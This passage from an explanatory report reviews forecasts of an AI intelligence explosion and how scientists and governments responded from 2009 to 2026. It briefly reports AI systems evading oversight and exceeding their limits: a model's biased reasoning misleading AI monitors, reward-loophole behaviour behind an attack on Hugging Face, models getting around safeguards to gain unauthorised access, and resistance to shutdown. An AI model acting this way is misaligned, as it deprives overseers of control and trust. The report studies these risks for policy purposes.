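People who answer surveys about AI may differ from those who ignore them, and this can greatly affect the results. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, respondents on average gave an 18 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, but those from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors gave 8 per cent. Many of the others had attended conferences on AGI, which attract people who take the subject seriously.

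The effect can be much larger when an audience selects itself. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, which used nearly the same extinction question as Grace and colleagues. Before the event, the median answer was around 50 per cent, ten times the AI researchers' figure. Differences in wording and the two years between the surveys may explain part of the gap, but people who fear AI are also more likely to attend a discussion of its existential risk.

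Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. That helps, but the people who replied could still differ in opinion from those who did not. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. If the people who did not reply were only half as likely to give that answer, the lower figure would fall to about 22 per cent of everyone invited, which is still a large minority. The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues has the same weakness, since they emailed 99,516 authors and analysed answers from about 4 per cent.

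Critics also object to the questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought its questions took human-level AI for granted and were written from the viewpoint of people who fear doom. O'Donovan and colleagues add that an organisation focused on existential risk runs the series. If many sceptics refused for Dietterich's reason, the results would exaggerate the concern. But O'Donovan and colleagues want policymakers to concentrate on present harms, and a question that allows only one worry suits that position.

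LEAP has also had trouble with wording. In an early round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists to predict what the panel would later think, then reported the answers as if they were the panellists' own probabilities. It corrected the report after readers pointed out the mistake, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

Incentives may also shape researchers' views. Companies attract investment by promising rapid progress, and some of Field and colleagues' participants thought this encouraged exaggeration. People who believe in transformative AI are also more likely to join AI companies. Academics have the opposite incentive, because their field has a history of broken promises and their colleagues reward criticism. One company researcher claimed that academics feared losing funding if they discussed transformative AI. Company staff see unreleased models before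 anyone else, which is a reason to give more weight to their views on the next year or two, but this access helps them much less in judging whether society would cope.

### Did researchers think it was too distant?

The dates researchers give depend on the question. In surveys since 2012, the median date for machines that can do most professions or every task has never been later than 2061, within the lifetimes of many respondents. But when Grace and colleagues asked about occupations instead, the median was about a century away or more in every round. The same surveys therefore offered evidence both that researchers thought the matter remote and that they did not.

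The AAAI's survey of 475 members can give a similar impression. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76 per cent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. But that is a judgement about a method, and someone who holds it may still expect a better method soon.

The too-distant view also includes the claim that planning can wait, and opinion on this has changed. In 2016 just under half of the respondents wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, though the rest were not necessarily against such research. By 2023 about 70 per cent wanted it to have more priority.

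*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies by the summer of 2026, asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. The petition doesn't show what share of employees agree with it, because it counts only those who signed. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

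In the surveys that asked, AI researchers as a group never gave an intelligence explosion a negligible chance. A 2009 panel of AI scientists had been sceptical, but by 2016 the median survey respondent gave AI a 10 per cent chance of becoming vastly better than people within two years of reaching their level. Even so, many researchers reached the same practical conclusion as people who thought an intelligence explosion too distant to plan for. They gave it substantial odds when asked, but otherwise seldom thought about it.

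## How past forecasts have fared, and what markets imply

People who think an intelligence explosion is too distant to plan for often argue that others have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s and have always been wrong. The best-known dated predictions give this argument some support. Simon and Minsky, in the table below, were among the founders of AI research.

| Forecaster | Claim | Outcome by December 2026 |
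|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing, 1950 | By about 2000, a computer would fool 30 per cent of questioners in a five-minute conversation | Missed; language models managed it in the 2020s |
| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Within 20 years, machines would be able to do any work a person can do | Failed |
| I. J. Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist by 2000 | Failed |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | "Within a generation", people would have substantially solved the problem of creating AI | Failed |
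| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030, or Vinge would be surprised | Open |
| Ray Kurzweil, 2005 | AI would reach human level by 2029, and the singularity would come in 2045 | Both open |

Every forecast here whose date has passed got the date wrong. But Vinge and Kurzweil could still be right, and more cautious forecasts have barely been tested. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) reported that many researchers expected AGI in 20 to 100 years, which means the mid-2030s at the earliest. Turing's prediction also shows that a forecaster can be wrong about the date by decades and still be right that something will happen.

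Famous predictions are a biased sample, too. AI Impacts (2015), a project that studies AI forecasts, notes that people who expect human-level AI within a decade have more reason to talk about it than people who expect it in a century. Publishers also prefer more alarming claims. The six public predictions from before 1980 in AI Impacts' collection all gave unusually early dates, but the project notes that an early survey of about ten times as many people did not. Most of the computer scientists in that survey correctly thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014, but they are rarely quoted.

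### Always twenty years away

The usual evidence that experts cannot predict when human-level AI will arrive comes from *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). Its database contains 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave some date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

Armstrong and Sotala tested the joke that AI is always 15 to 25 years away, which is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important but too far off to embarrass them during their career. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34 per cent) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 others (39 per cent). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that experts seemed to add nothing. They found no support for another popular theory, that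 people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death.

Armstrong and Sotala also explained why expertise might not help. Experts tend to be reliable when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. People who predict human-level AI are predicting a machine that has never existed, and they usually don't find out for decades whether they were right. Armstrong and Sotala added that people can predict "grind", or steady work along a known path, much better than "insight". Their example of an insight whose timing is very hard to predict was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude found in November 2026.

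Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the published data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column about how each person reached their prediction, in which "expert authority" was one possible entry. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction, so their study is no longer evidence that experts do as badly as everyone else, though it does not show that they do better.

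Some of the clustering remained when Armstrong sorted the forecasters again, with 36 per cent of all the predictions falling 10 to 25 years ahead. The share was 54 per cent among AGI researchers and 27 per cent among other AI researchers. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* kept 65 predictions after removing duplicates and other unsuitable entries. Those made before 2000 placed AI about as far ahead as later ones did, which is not very surprising because most of the 65 were made within 20 years of one another.

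If people say "20 years" whatever the evidence, we learn very little when they say it again, but that doesn't mean the true date is later. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that anyone using such predictions should be far less certain of the date, which makes early dates more plausible as well as late ones.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Short-range forecasts can be checked against outcomes, and recently most have erred in the opposite direction, by underestimating progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including some Todd made as a member of the LEAP panel.

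| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
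| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic about FrontierMath than most of the panel. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

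Earlier results for superforecasters point the same way. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Superforecasters earned their reputation largely on political questions, where it often helps to assume that things will stay roughly as they are, but that assumption works badly for something that doubles every few months.

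The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher expected AI to need about 30 years to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. AI solved one in less than two years. Todd had given this only a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Several of the misses in the table share a cause. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, and Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, so these forecasts were too low. Todd's revenue forecast was too high, with a median of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026.

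Some groups did well. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7, although the same forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed researchers' forecasts for 32 milestones from the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, and judged them "just right" overall after six years. AI forecasters therefore do not always err in the same direction, and adding ten years to their predictions would have made many recent forecasts worse.

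A more consistent fault is overconfidence. Carlini, in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked people for ranges they were 90 per cent sure would contain the answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and far apart that no possible answer would have fallen within more than half of them. Forecasts can also become outdated quickly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes predicting in January 2026 that the best model would have a time horizon of about 24 hours on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. Within weeks METR measured 12 hours, up from about five, and by March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative.

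### AI 2027 and its revisions

The most closely watched forecast of an intelligence explosion is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before. In the scenario, a company called OpenBrain automates coding and then AI research, and superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027. The scenario has two endings, one catastrophic and one in which the company slows down and humanity has a chance.

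The year 2027 was roughly the forecasters' single most likely year for AGI, though many readers took it to be the date they expected. The most likely year can come well before the median when there is a long tail of later possibilities. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the median forecasts for AGI at publication as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for his co-author Eli Lifland. By January 2026 their medians had moved to the end of 2030 and the start of 2035, respectively, and several newspapers reported the change as a retreat.

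*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then gave earlier dates for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put his median at November 2027. Lifland's median was January 2030, with an 80 per cent range from June 2027 to October 2070.

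In November they revised their forecasts again after METR's audit of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's figures that AI progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. By then, a company would rather have its research done by AI alone than by the world's best human team working without AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all office work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

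Measurable progress has been somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that it had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and the August update raised this to between 70 and 90 per cent. At 75 per cent, a development that the scenario placed two years after publication would take two years and eight months, a small error compared with those in forecasts from the 1960s.

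The scenario underestimated revenue. It put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion, according to Todd. Apolo's *AI 2027 in 2026* (2026) adds that AI began finding serious software vulnerabilities on its own months earlier than the scenario predicted. The scenario's political predictions were less accurate. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, that the leading companies' security was weaker than predicted, and that a survey used to track public concern about AI had shown no increase.

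The authors graded their own work and chose how to average the results, so some caution is warranted. An outside grader reached a similarly mixed verdict on *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as wrong (that freely available models would fade), two as open and two as too early to judge.

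### What interest rates imply

Bond prices might be more disciplined forecasts than essays, because investors lose money when they are wrong. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed a test using real interest rates, which are adjusted for inflation. They argued that these rates should rise if people expect AI either to cause explosive growth or to kill everyone.

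People save in order to spend later. If they expect to be far richer later, extra money will matter less to them then, so they would rather spend it now. If they expect to be dead, they have no reason to save. In either case, borrowers have to offer a higher rate to persuade anyone to lend. A standard approximation is

R = ρ + θg + m

where R is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, θ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer, and m is the yearly chance of extinction. With ρ at 1 per cent, θ at 1 and growth at 2 per cent, R is 3 per cent. Expected growth of 30 per cent a year would raise it to 31 per cent. Ordinary growth with a 10 per cent yearly chance of extinction would raise it to 13 per cent.

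Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that real rates tended to be higher where people expected faster growth, as the formula predicts. Long-term real rates were low at the time, so they concluded that markets did not expect either kind of transformation within about 30 years.

The yield on 30-year inflation-protected American government bonds rose from below zero in 2021 to about 2.5 per cent in 2025. But most of the rise came in 2022, when central banks were fighting inflation, and government borrowing may explain much of the rest. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, tries to isolate the effect of AI by examining bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell after the releases and stayed lower for weeks. If the releases had made investors expect explosive growth or extinction sooner, yields should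 have risen.

The test is much less sensitive to modest probabilities than the formula suggests. A bond that makes one payment in 30 years should lose about 10 per cent of its value today if there is a 10 per cent chance that by then everyone will be dead or so rich that the payment is almost worthless to them. Spread over 30 years, that loss adds only about 0.35 percentage points to the yearly yield, an increase that ordinary market movements could easily hide. A 50 per cent chance would add about 2.3 points.

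Investors who disagree with the market may also be unable to correct it. They could bet that long-term rates will rise, but they would bear losses until other investors agreed with them, and they could not collect their winnings if humanity went extinct. The formula also treats society as one average person. If the gains from AI went mostly to a few owners while everyone else feared losing their jobs, many people might save more, which would push rates down.

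Bond prices are therefore reasonable evidence that investors as a group were not confident of a transformation in the next few decades, but weak evidence against a one in ten chance of it.

### Current dates for automated research

AI companies and people close to them give much earlier dates for AGI than bond prices imply or than the LEAP panel's median of about 2050. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but it has not given a probability of meeting that target. In September 2026 it reported that it had met its earlier goal of an "automated research intern".

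In a May 2026 post that Apolo quotes, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a chance of 60 per cent or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, bases this partly on time horizons, arguing that much of an AI researcher's work breaks down into tasks of a few hours, which models can now often do. Chan and colleagues extend similar trends and tentatively conclude that by mid-2028 AI will be able to carry out research projects lasting months.

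Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for making a prediction that could be proved wrong, but says it is unlikely to come true and that it would have been better if Anthropic had also predicted some intermediate steps.

The AI Futures Project's simplest calculation shows how much such dates depend on their inputs. In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast and that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months. He also estimated that coding would be fully automated when programmers were 20 times as fast. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, so the date is May 2028. If the gain doubled every three and a half months instead, the date would be November 2027. If it doubled every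 five months but programmers were only 1.2 times as fast at the start, the date would be May 2029.

In November, Lifland and colleagues used several other methods, most of which gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the methods depend on the same few sources: Anthropic's data, its employees' estimates of their own productivity, and METR's partly redacted report.

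### Why good benchmark forecasts are not enough

A forecaster can predict benchmark scores well by extending a trend, but an intelligence explosion would change the trend. Suppose one person thinks the returns to research effort, r, are 0.7 and another thinks they are 1.5. While people still do most of the research, both might make the same forecasts for FrontierMath and be equally accurate. They would disagree only about what happens after AI takes over the research. Most of *AI 2027*'s record so far covers the years before its predicted takeoff, so that record is a poor test of the takeoff forecast.

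Benchmarks also contain unusually convenient tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons are about 20 times longer on easy-to-check software tasks than on METR's tests, and two or three times shorter on typical internal tasks at AI companies. A perfect forecast for the first kind of task could therefore be wrong by a factor of 40 or more about the work that matters for AI research. Apolo describes a METR study in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code they reviewed, all of which had passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

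Forecasters can also be wrong about AI's capabilities but right about their effects. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, but they greatly underestimated how good models would be at mathematics. So forecasters who underestimate progress on benchmarks do not necessarily underestimate everything else.

One scored forecast concerns the feedback loop directly. In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast in November. If METR is right, people who already expected an intelligence explosion underestimated how soon AI would accelerate its own development. But at the low end of METR's range, where overall progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, AI's contribution would be a factor of about 1.2,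 and the forecast might not have been wrong.

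## What scientific bodies and governments have said, from 2009 to 2026

In August 2009 a panel of leading AI researchers advised telling the public that an intelligence explosion was unlikely. In September 2026 two of its members, Eric Horvitz and Sheila McIlraith, co-wrote a paper urging governments to prepare for one. In the years between, scientists and officials gave four main reasons for setting the prospect aside: human-level AI was far off, an explosion might not follow from it, present problems were more pressing, and nothing useful could be done yet.

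### The AAAI panel of 2009

Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, set up the panel in 2008 as president of the AAAI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. It had 25 members, according to AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, and 19 of them met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Horvitz and Selman (2009) gave an interim summary of the panel's views in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*.

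One group of panellists reviewed earlier writing on the idea that computers might design computers more intelligent than themselves. Horvitz and Selman report "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The group wanted researchers to explain to outsiders that such outcomes were unlikely, and to turn attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". Two other groups discussed those challenges, which included protecting privacy, building programs that could explain their reasoning, and deciding who is liable when an autonomous system causes damage.

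The summary contains almost no argument against an explosion. Horvitz and Selman mention a rationale for scientists' "overall comfort" but do not explain it. The closest they come to giving a reason is a comparison with the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where molecular biologists discussed the risks of recombinant DNA. The biologists had recently learned to modify genetic material and had suspended some of their research. AI, by contrast, had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and its researchers found the pace somewhat disappointing. This gradual progress was a fair reason to think human-level AI was not imminent, but it had little bearing on what would happen once somebody built it.

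Some members of the panel wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" better, separate its possible forms and find out how likely they were. Research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems had broader support. It was odd to ask for research into how likely an explosion was while advising scientists to announce that it was unlikely.

Horvitz and Selman knew of no criminals or hostile governments using AI for malicious purposes, but the panel still thought it wise to invest in defences before any evidence of such attacks appeared. The panel seems to have treated an intelligence explosion differently because it thought one improbable, rather than because it lay in the future.

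### Selman's account of what changed

Selman looked back on the panel about five years later, in slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*. He wrote that the general feeling in 2009 had been that AI needed careful study but that there was "no high urgency for immediate action". Warnings had come from outside the field, and panellists had found them alarmist. By the time of the slides, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds.

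Selman's main explanation was that machines had begun to see and hear. For decades, researchers had written programs that could reason and plan but needed people to describe the world to them. Neural networks could now provide that description, which made many older techniques useful at once. The basic ideas behind these networks dated from the 1980s but needed more data and computing power to work well. Hardly anyone had predicted the networks' success, and many researchers had given up on them. The experts who found progress disappointing in 2009 had therefore overlooked the method that would soon speed it up.

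He also listed what was still missing, including common sense. For example, if a machine read that a large ball crashed through a table because it was made of Styrofoam, the machine would need to work out that "it" meant the table. Language models now handle questions like this easily.

Concern had grown, but Selman saw "no consensus on what should be done". The biologists of 1975 could physically contain risky experiments and ban a few of them. AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but could hardly restrict underlying techniques such as face recognition, which already existed and had ordinary uses. Selman thought it more promising to build in safeguards, either by proving limits on a system's behaviour or by having separate AI modules watch over it. Companies now use AI monitors like these, though Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 shows that a model's biased reasoning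 can mislead the monitors.

### The White House report of 2016

The American government gave its own reasons for waiting in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council coordinates science policy across federal departments. Its technology committee judged that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". The reasoning went as follows:

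1. Existing AI could handle only particular tasks, and a "broad chasm" separated it from general AI. Decades of attempts to cross it by extending narrow systems had achieved little.
2. The consensus among private-sector experts was that general AI would not arrive for at least decades. The committee agreed.
3. Even then, an intelligence explosion was far from certain and might not be possible. Machine intelligence might continue to rise gradually after passing the human level.
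4. In the near to medium term, the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies whether or not the fears were justified.
5. The best way to prepare was therefore to deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, while funding research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

The fourth step matters most because, if it is right, the government does not need to know when general AI will arrive or whether an intelligence explosion would follow. But the committee did not compare the two sets of policies item by item. It accepted that prudence required "some attention" to harmful superintelligence, as long as this was not the main driver of policy.

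The officials were more confident about timing than their evidence justified. John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the government's chief technology officer, wrote in a covering letter that machines were very unlikely to match people's general intelligence within 20 years, or by about 2036. A footnote gave a much wider range of expert opinion, from 2030 to centuries away. It also warned against optimism, citing Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, which took 40 years.

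A survey cited later in the same document is hard to reconcile with the letter, because half of the AI researchers surveyed gave human-level AI at least an even chance of arriving by 2040. For both judgements to be right, the chance would have to rise from very low to about one half in four years. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, which quotes the passage, nevertheless called the government's position "very promising", because the government had acknowledged the debate and recommended research on long-term capabilities.

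The council also asked how the government would recognise that general AI was getting close. Researchers at its workshops suggested three kinds of evidence: a single system that could do a wide range of loosely defined tasks, a single method that replaced several separate ones, and a way to apply what a machine had learned on one task to many others. Today's language models have largely met these criteria for work done on a computer, and the period in which Holdren and Smith thought general AI very unlikely still has about ten years left.

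President Obama gave another reason in an interview that MIRI quotes. He had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats, but saw some prudence in choosing benchmarks that would show general AI "developing on the horizon". If it took three or five decades, he said, the next generations would "be able to see it coming and figure it out". This assumes that the approach would be visible and slow, but an explosion that began with unreleased models inside one company might be fast and hidden.

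### The advice the government received

The White House had asked for comments in June 2016 and received 161. In one that MIRI reproduces, Stephen Smith, writing for the AAAI, said that most AI researchers doubted the prospect of superintelligence. He thought successes such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had misled people into believing that machines had general intelligence. He argued that research should not suffer because of "false perceptions of threat". But he also called for a discipline of AI safety engineering. He warned that autonomous systems could act too fast and on too large a scale for people to supervise, and suggested that the government consider limits on their speed and scale.

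Sven Koenig, writing for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, said that superintelligence was "decades away and might never be realized". He feared that exaggerated hopes would end in disappointment and a backlash against AI research. This worry was reasonable, but it gave scientific bodies a motive to play down dramatic possibilities regardless of how likely they were.

In other submissions, some critics poorly understood the argument they rejected. Tim Day, of the US Chamber of Commerce, wrote that fears of rogue AI rested on the idea that machines could become sentient, but Omohundro's chess robot needs no feelings to resist being switched off. Ryan Hagemann, of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, made the better point that nobody had been able to quantify the risk, so officials should not speak as if it were known.

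It was not true that nobody had proposed anything to do. Nick Bostrom listed four "shovel ready" research problems:

- supervising a system when feedback on its work is scarce;
- removing its incentive to resist interruption;
- stopping it from finding loopholes in its reward;
- teaching it what people value.

Something close to the third problem caused the attack on Hugging Face ten years later. The National Science and Technology Council did recommend this kind of research, so its advice to wait applied more to policy than to science.

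A month before the council's report, Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, by Stone, Brooks, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2016). They found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, because nobody had built a machine with lasting goals of its own or was likely to soon. They concentrated on how AI would affect daily life by 2030. Five of the 17 authors (Peter Stone, Oren Etzioni, Sarit Kraus, David Parkes and Milind Tambe) had also served on the 2009 panel. The AAAI had convened that panel and made its own submission in 2016, so these statements were less independent than they might appear.

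### How the reasons compare

| Source | Remoteness | Doubt about the mechanism | Present problems first | Nothing separate to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI panel, 2009 | Implied by slow progress | Yes, with little argument | Yes | No; some members wanted research |
| Selman's slides, about 2014 | Weakening | Not discussed | Not discussed | No agreement on what to do |
| Koenig's submission, 2016 | Decades away | Might never happen | Stressed what AI could do already | Not discussed |
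| White House report, 2016 | At least decades | Far from certain | Yes | Same near-term policies either way |

The remoteness of an intelligence explosion is the reason given most consistently. It was also the easiest reason to test, because anyone could watch whether AI was improving. Selman had begun to doubt it within a few years.

These sources give surprisingly little reason to doubt the mechanism of an intelligence explosion. None develops the arguments Thorstad later made about ideas becoming harder to find or about bottlenecks in research. The council put its doubt in a footnote, and the 2009 panel recorded its scepticism without explaining it. The documents are good evidence that experts thought an explosion unlikely, but weak evidence that they were right, because they contain no analysis to weigh against the growth models.

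The 2016 survey of AI researchers shows less unanimity than the official statements, since its median respondent gave a takeoff within two years a 10% chance. Someone could give that estimate and still call themselves sceptical, but a government told that researchers were "skeptical" might easily have assumed the chance was close to zero.

### Scientists change their position before governments do

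By 2024 a group of prominent scientists no longer thought powerful AI was safely remote. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* describes a paper published in *Science* that May by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, McIlraith and others. They wanted leaders to take seriously the possibility that AI would outperform people in many critical fields within that decade or the next. They thought governments' first guidelines were too weak for such rapid progress. One of them, Philip Torr, said it was time to move "from vague proposals to concrete commitments".

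In September 2025 a wider group, including economists and diplomats, asked for an international agreement on limits that no AI developer or user should cross. The Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) set the end of 2026 as the deadline for an agreement and listed loss of human control among the dangers. A few weeks before that deadline, governments are still discussing frameworks. Semafor had thought the United States and China were unlikely to slow down for such limits, and compared the long series of appeals to "experts screaming into the void".

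This reason for inaction differs from the earlier four. If a government sees no need to act because it believes an explosion is far off, evidence that the danger is real would persuade it to prepare. But a government that believes an explosion is near may still refuse to slow down if it expects a rival to carry on, and the same evidence might persuade it to hurry.

### The employees' statement of July 2026

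*Pacing the Frontier*, the petition from employees of leading AI companies, focuses on this problem. The signatories write that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They say society may need "the option to buy time", but no company or country wants to slow down alone. They therefore ask for a way to slow everyone down together, but not for a slowdown now.

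The list is notable less for its length than for the names at the top, which include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, wrote that people could benefit from "the coming intelligence explosion" if they built the tools first. Leo Gao, of OpenAI, compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, supported the request but warned that implementing it badly could make things worse. Signatories commented in a personal capacity, so their comments did not commit their employers.

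In September Amodei publicly called for slowing improvement in the best models, and within a day leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Connor Martin describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would accept a slowdown but fears that the others would take advantage of it. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors generally pay for growth. Martin attributes the sudden attention to Amodei's essay, the attack on Hugging Face, attempts to use AI for biological weapons research, and the gradual accumulation of warnings. Public attention rose mainly because control had failed, not because of any new finding about whether self-improvement would accelerate.

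### What 22 leaders asked for

Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026. It refers to AI systems that had got around safeguards in tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), but it does not mention self-improvement, automated research or an intelligence explosion either. The closest it comes is a sentence about scientists and executives who warn that AI could develop faster than people can manage the risks.

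Reported numbers of signatories differ because of what was counted. The published list has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, including both the president and the prime minister of Finland. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) reports 22 leaders from 20 countries. A day later there were 21 countries, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*. Most signatories were heads of state or government, but Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates were represented by their foreign ministers.

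The leaders wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before deploying a model, with independent evaluators given enough access to judge the risks. They wanted governments to agree on standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, check compliance and bring states together when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds.

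Such an institution could be useful in an intelligence explosion, since somebody would have to notice a sudden acceleration and call governments together. The testing proposal may be less useful, because if "deployment" means release to the public, a company could use a new model to build the next one for months before any outside evaluator saw it.

The main weakness of the call is that, as Stanciuc notes, the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed it. The developers closest to automating AI research are mostly American, and the strongest freely available models are Chinese. However, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement when Britain led the G20.

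Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, welcomed the leaders' call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, but asked for binding oversight. Brakel also cited the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk. A week before the leaders' call, Türk had urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement until research had made it safe. The leaders did not name recursive self-improvement directly.

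### From reassurance to preparation

Chan and colleagues then published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* on 28 September. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, McIlraith, Horvitz, who is now Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They call an explosion uncertain, a point Olson (2026) stressed in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*. But they argue that governments should treat preparation as urgent "at the highest levels", and they set three priorities.

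The first is to find out what is happening inside AI companies. Besides the standard reports described earlier, Chan and colleagues suggest that independent evaluators examine models before companies use them internally. Auditors could also work inside a company permanently, much as American nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants. These measures would fill the gap left by testing models only before public release.

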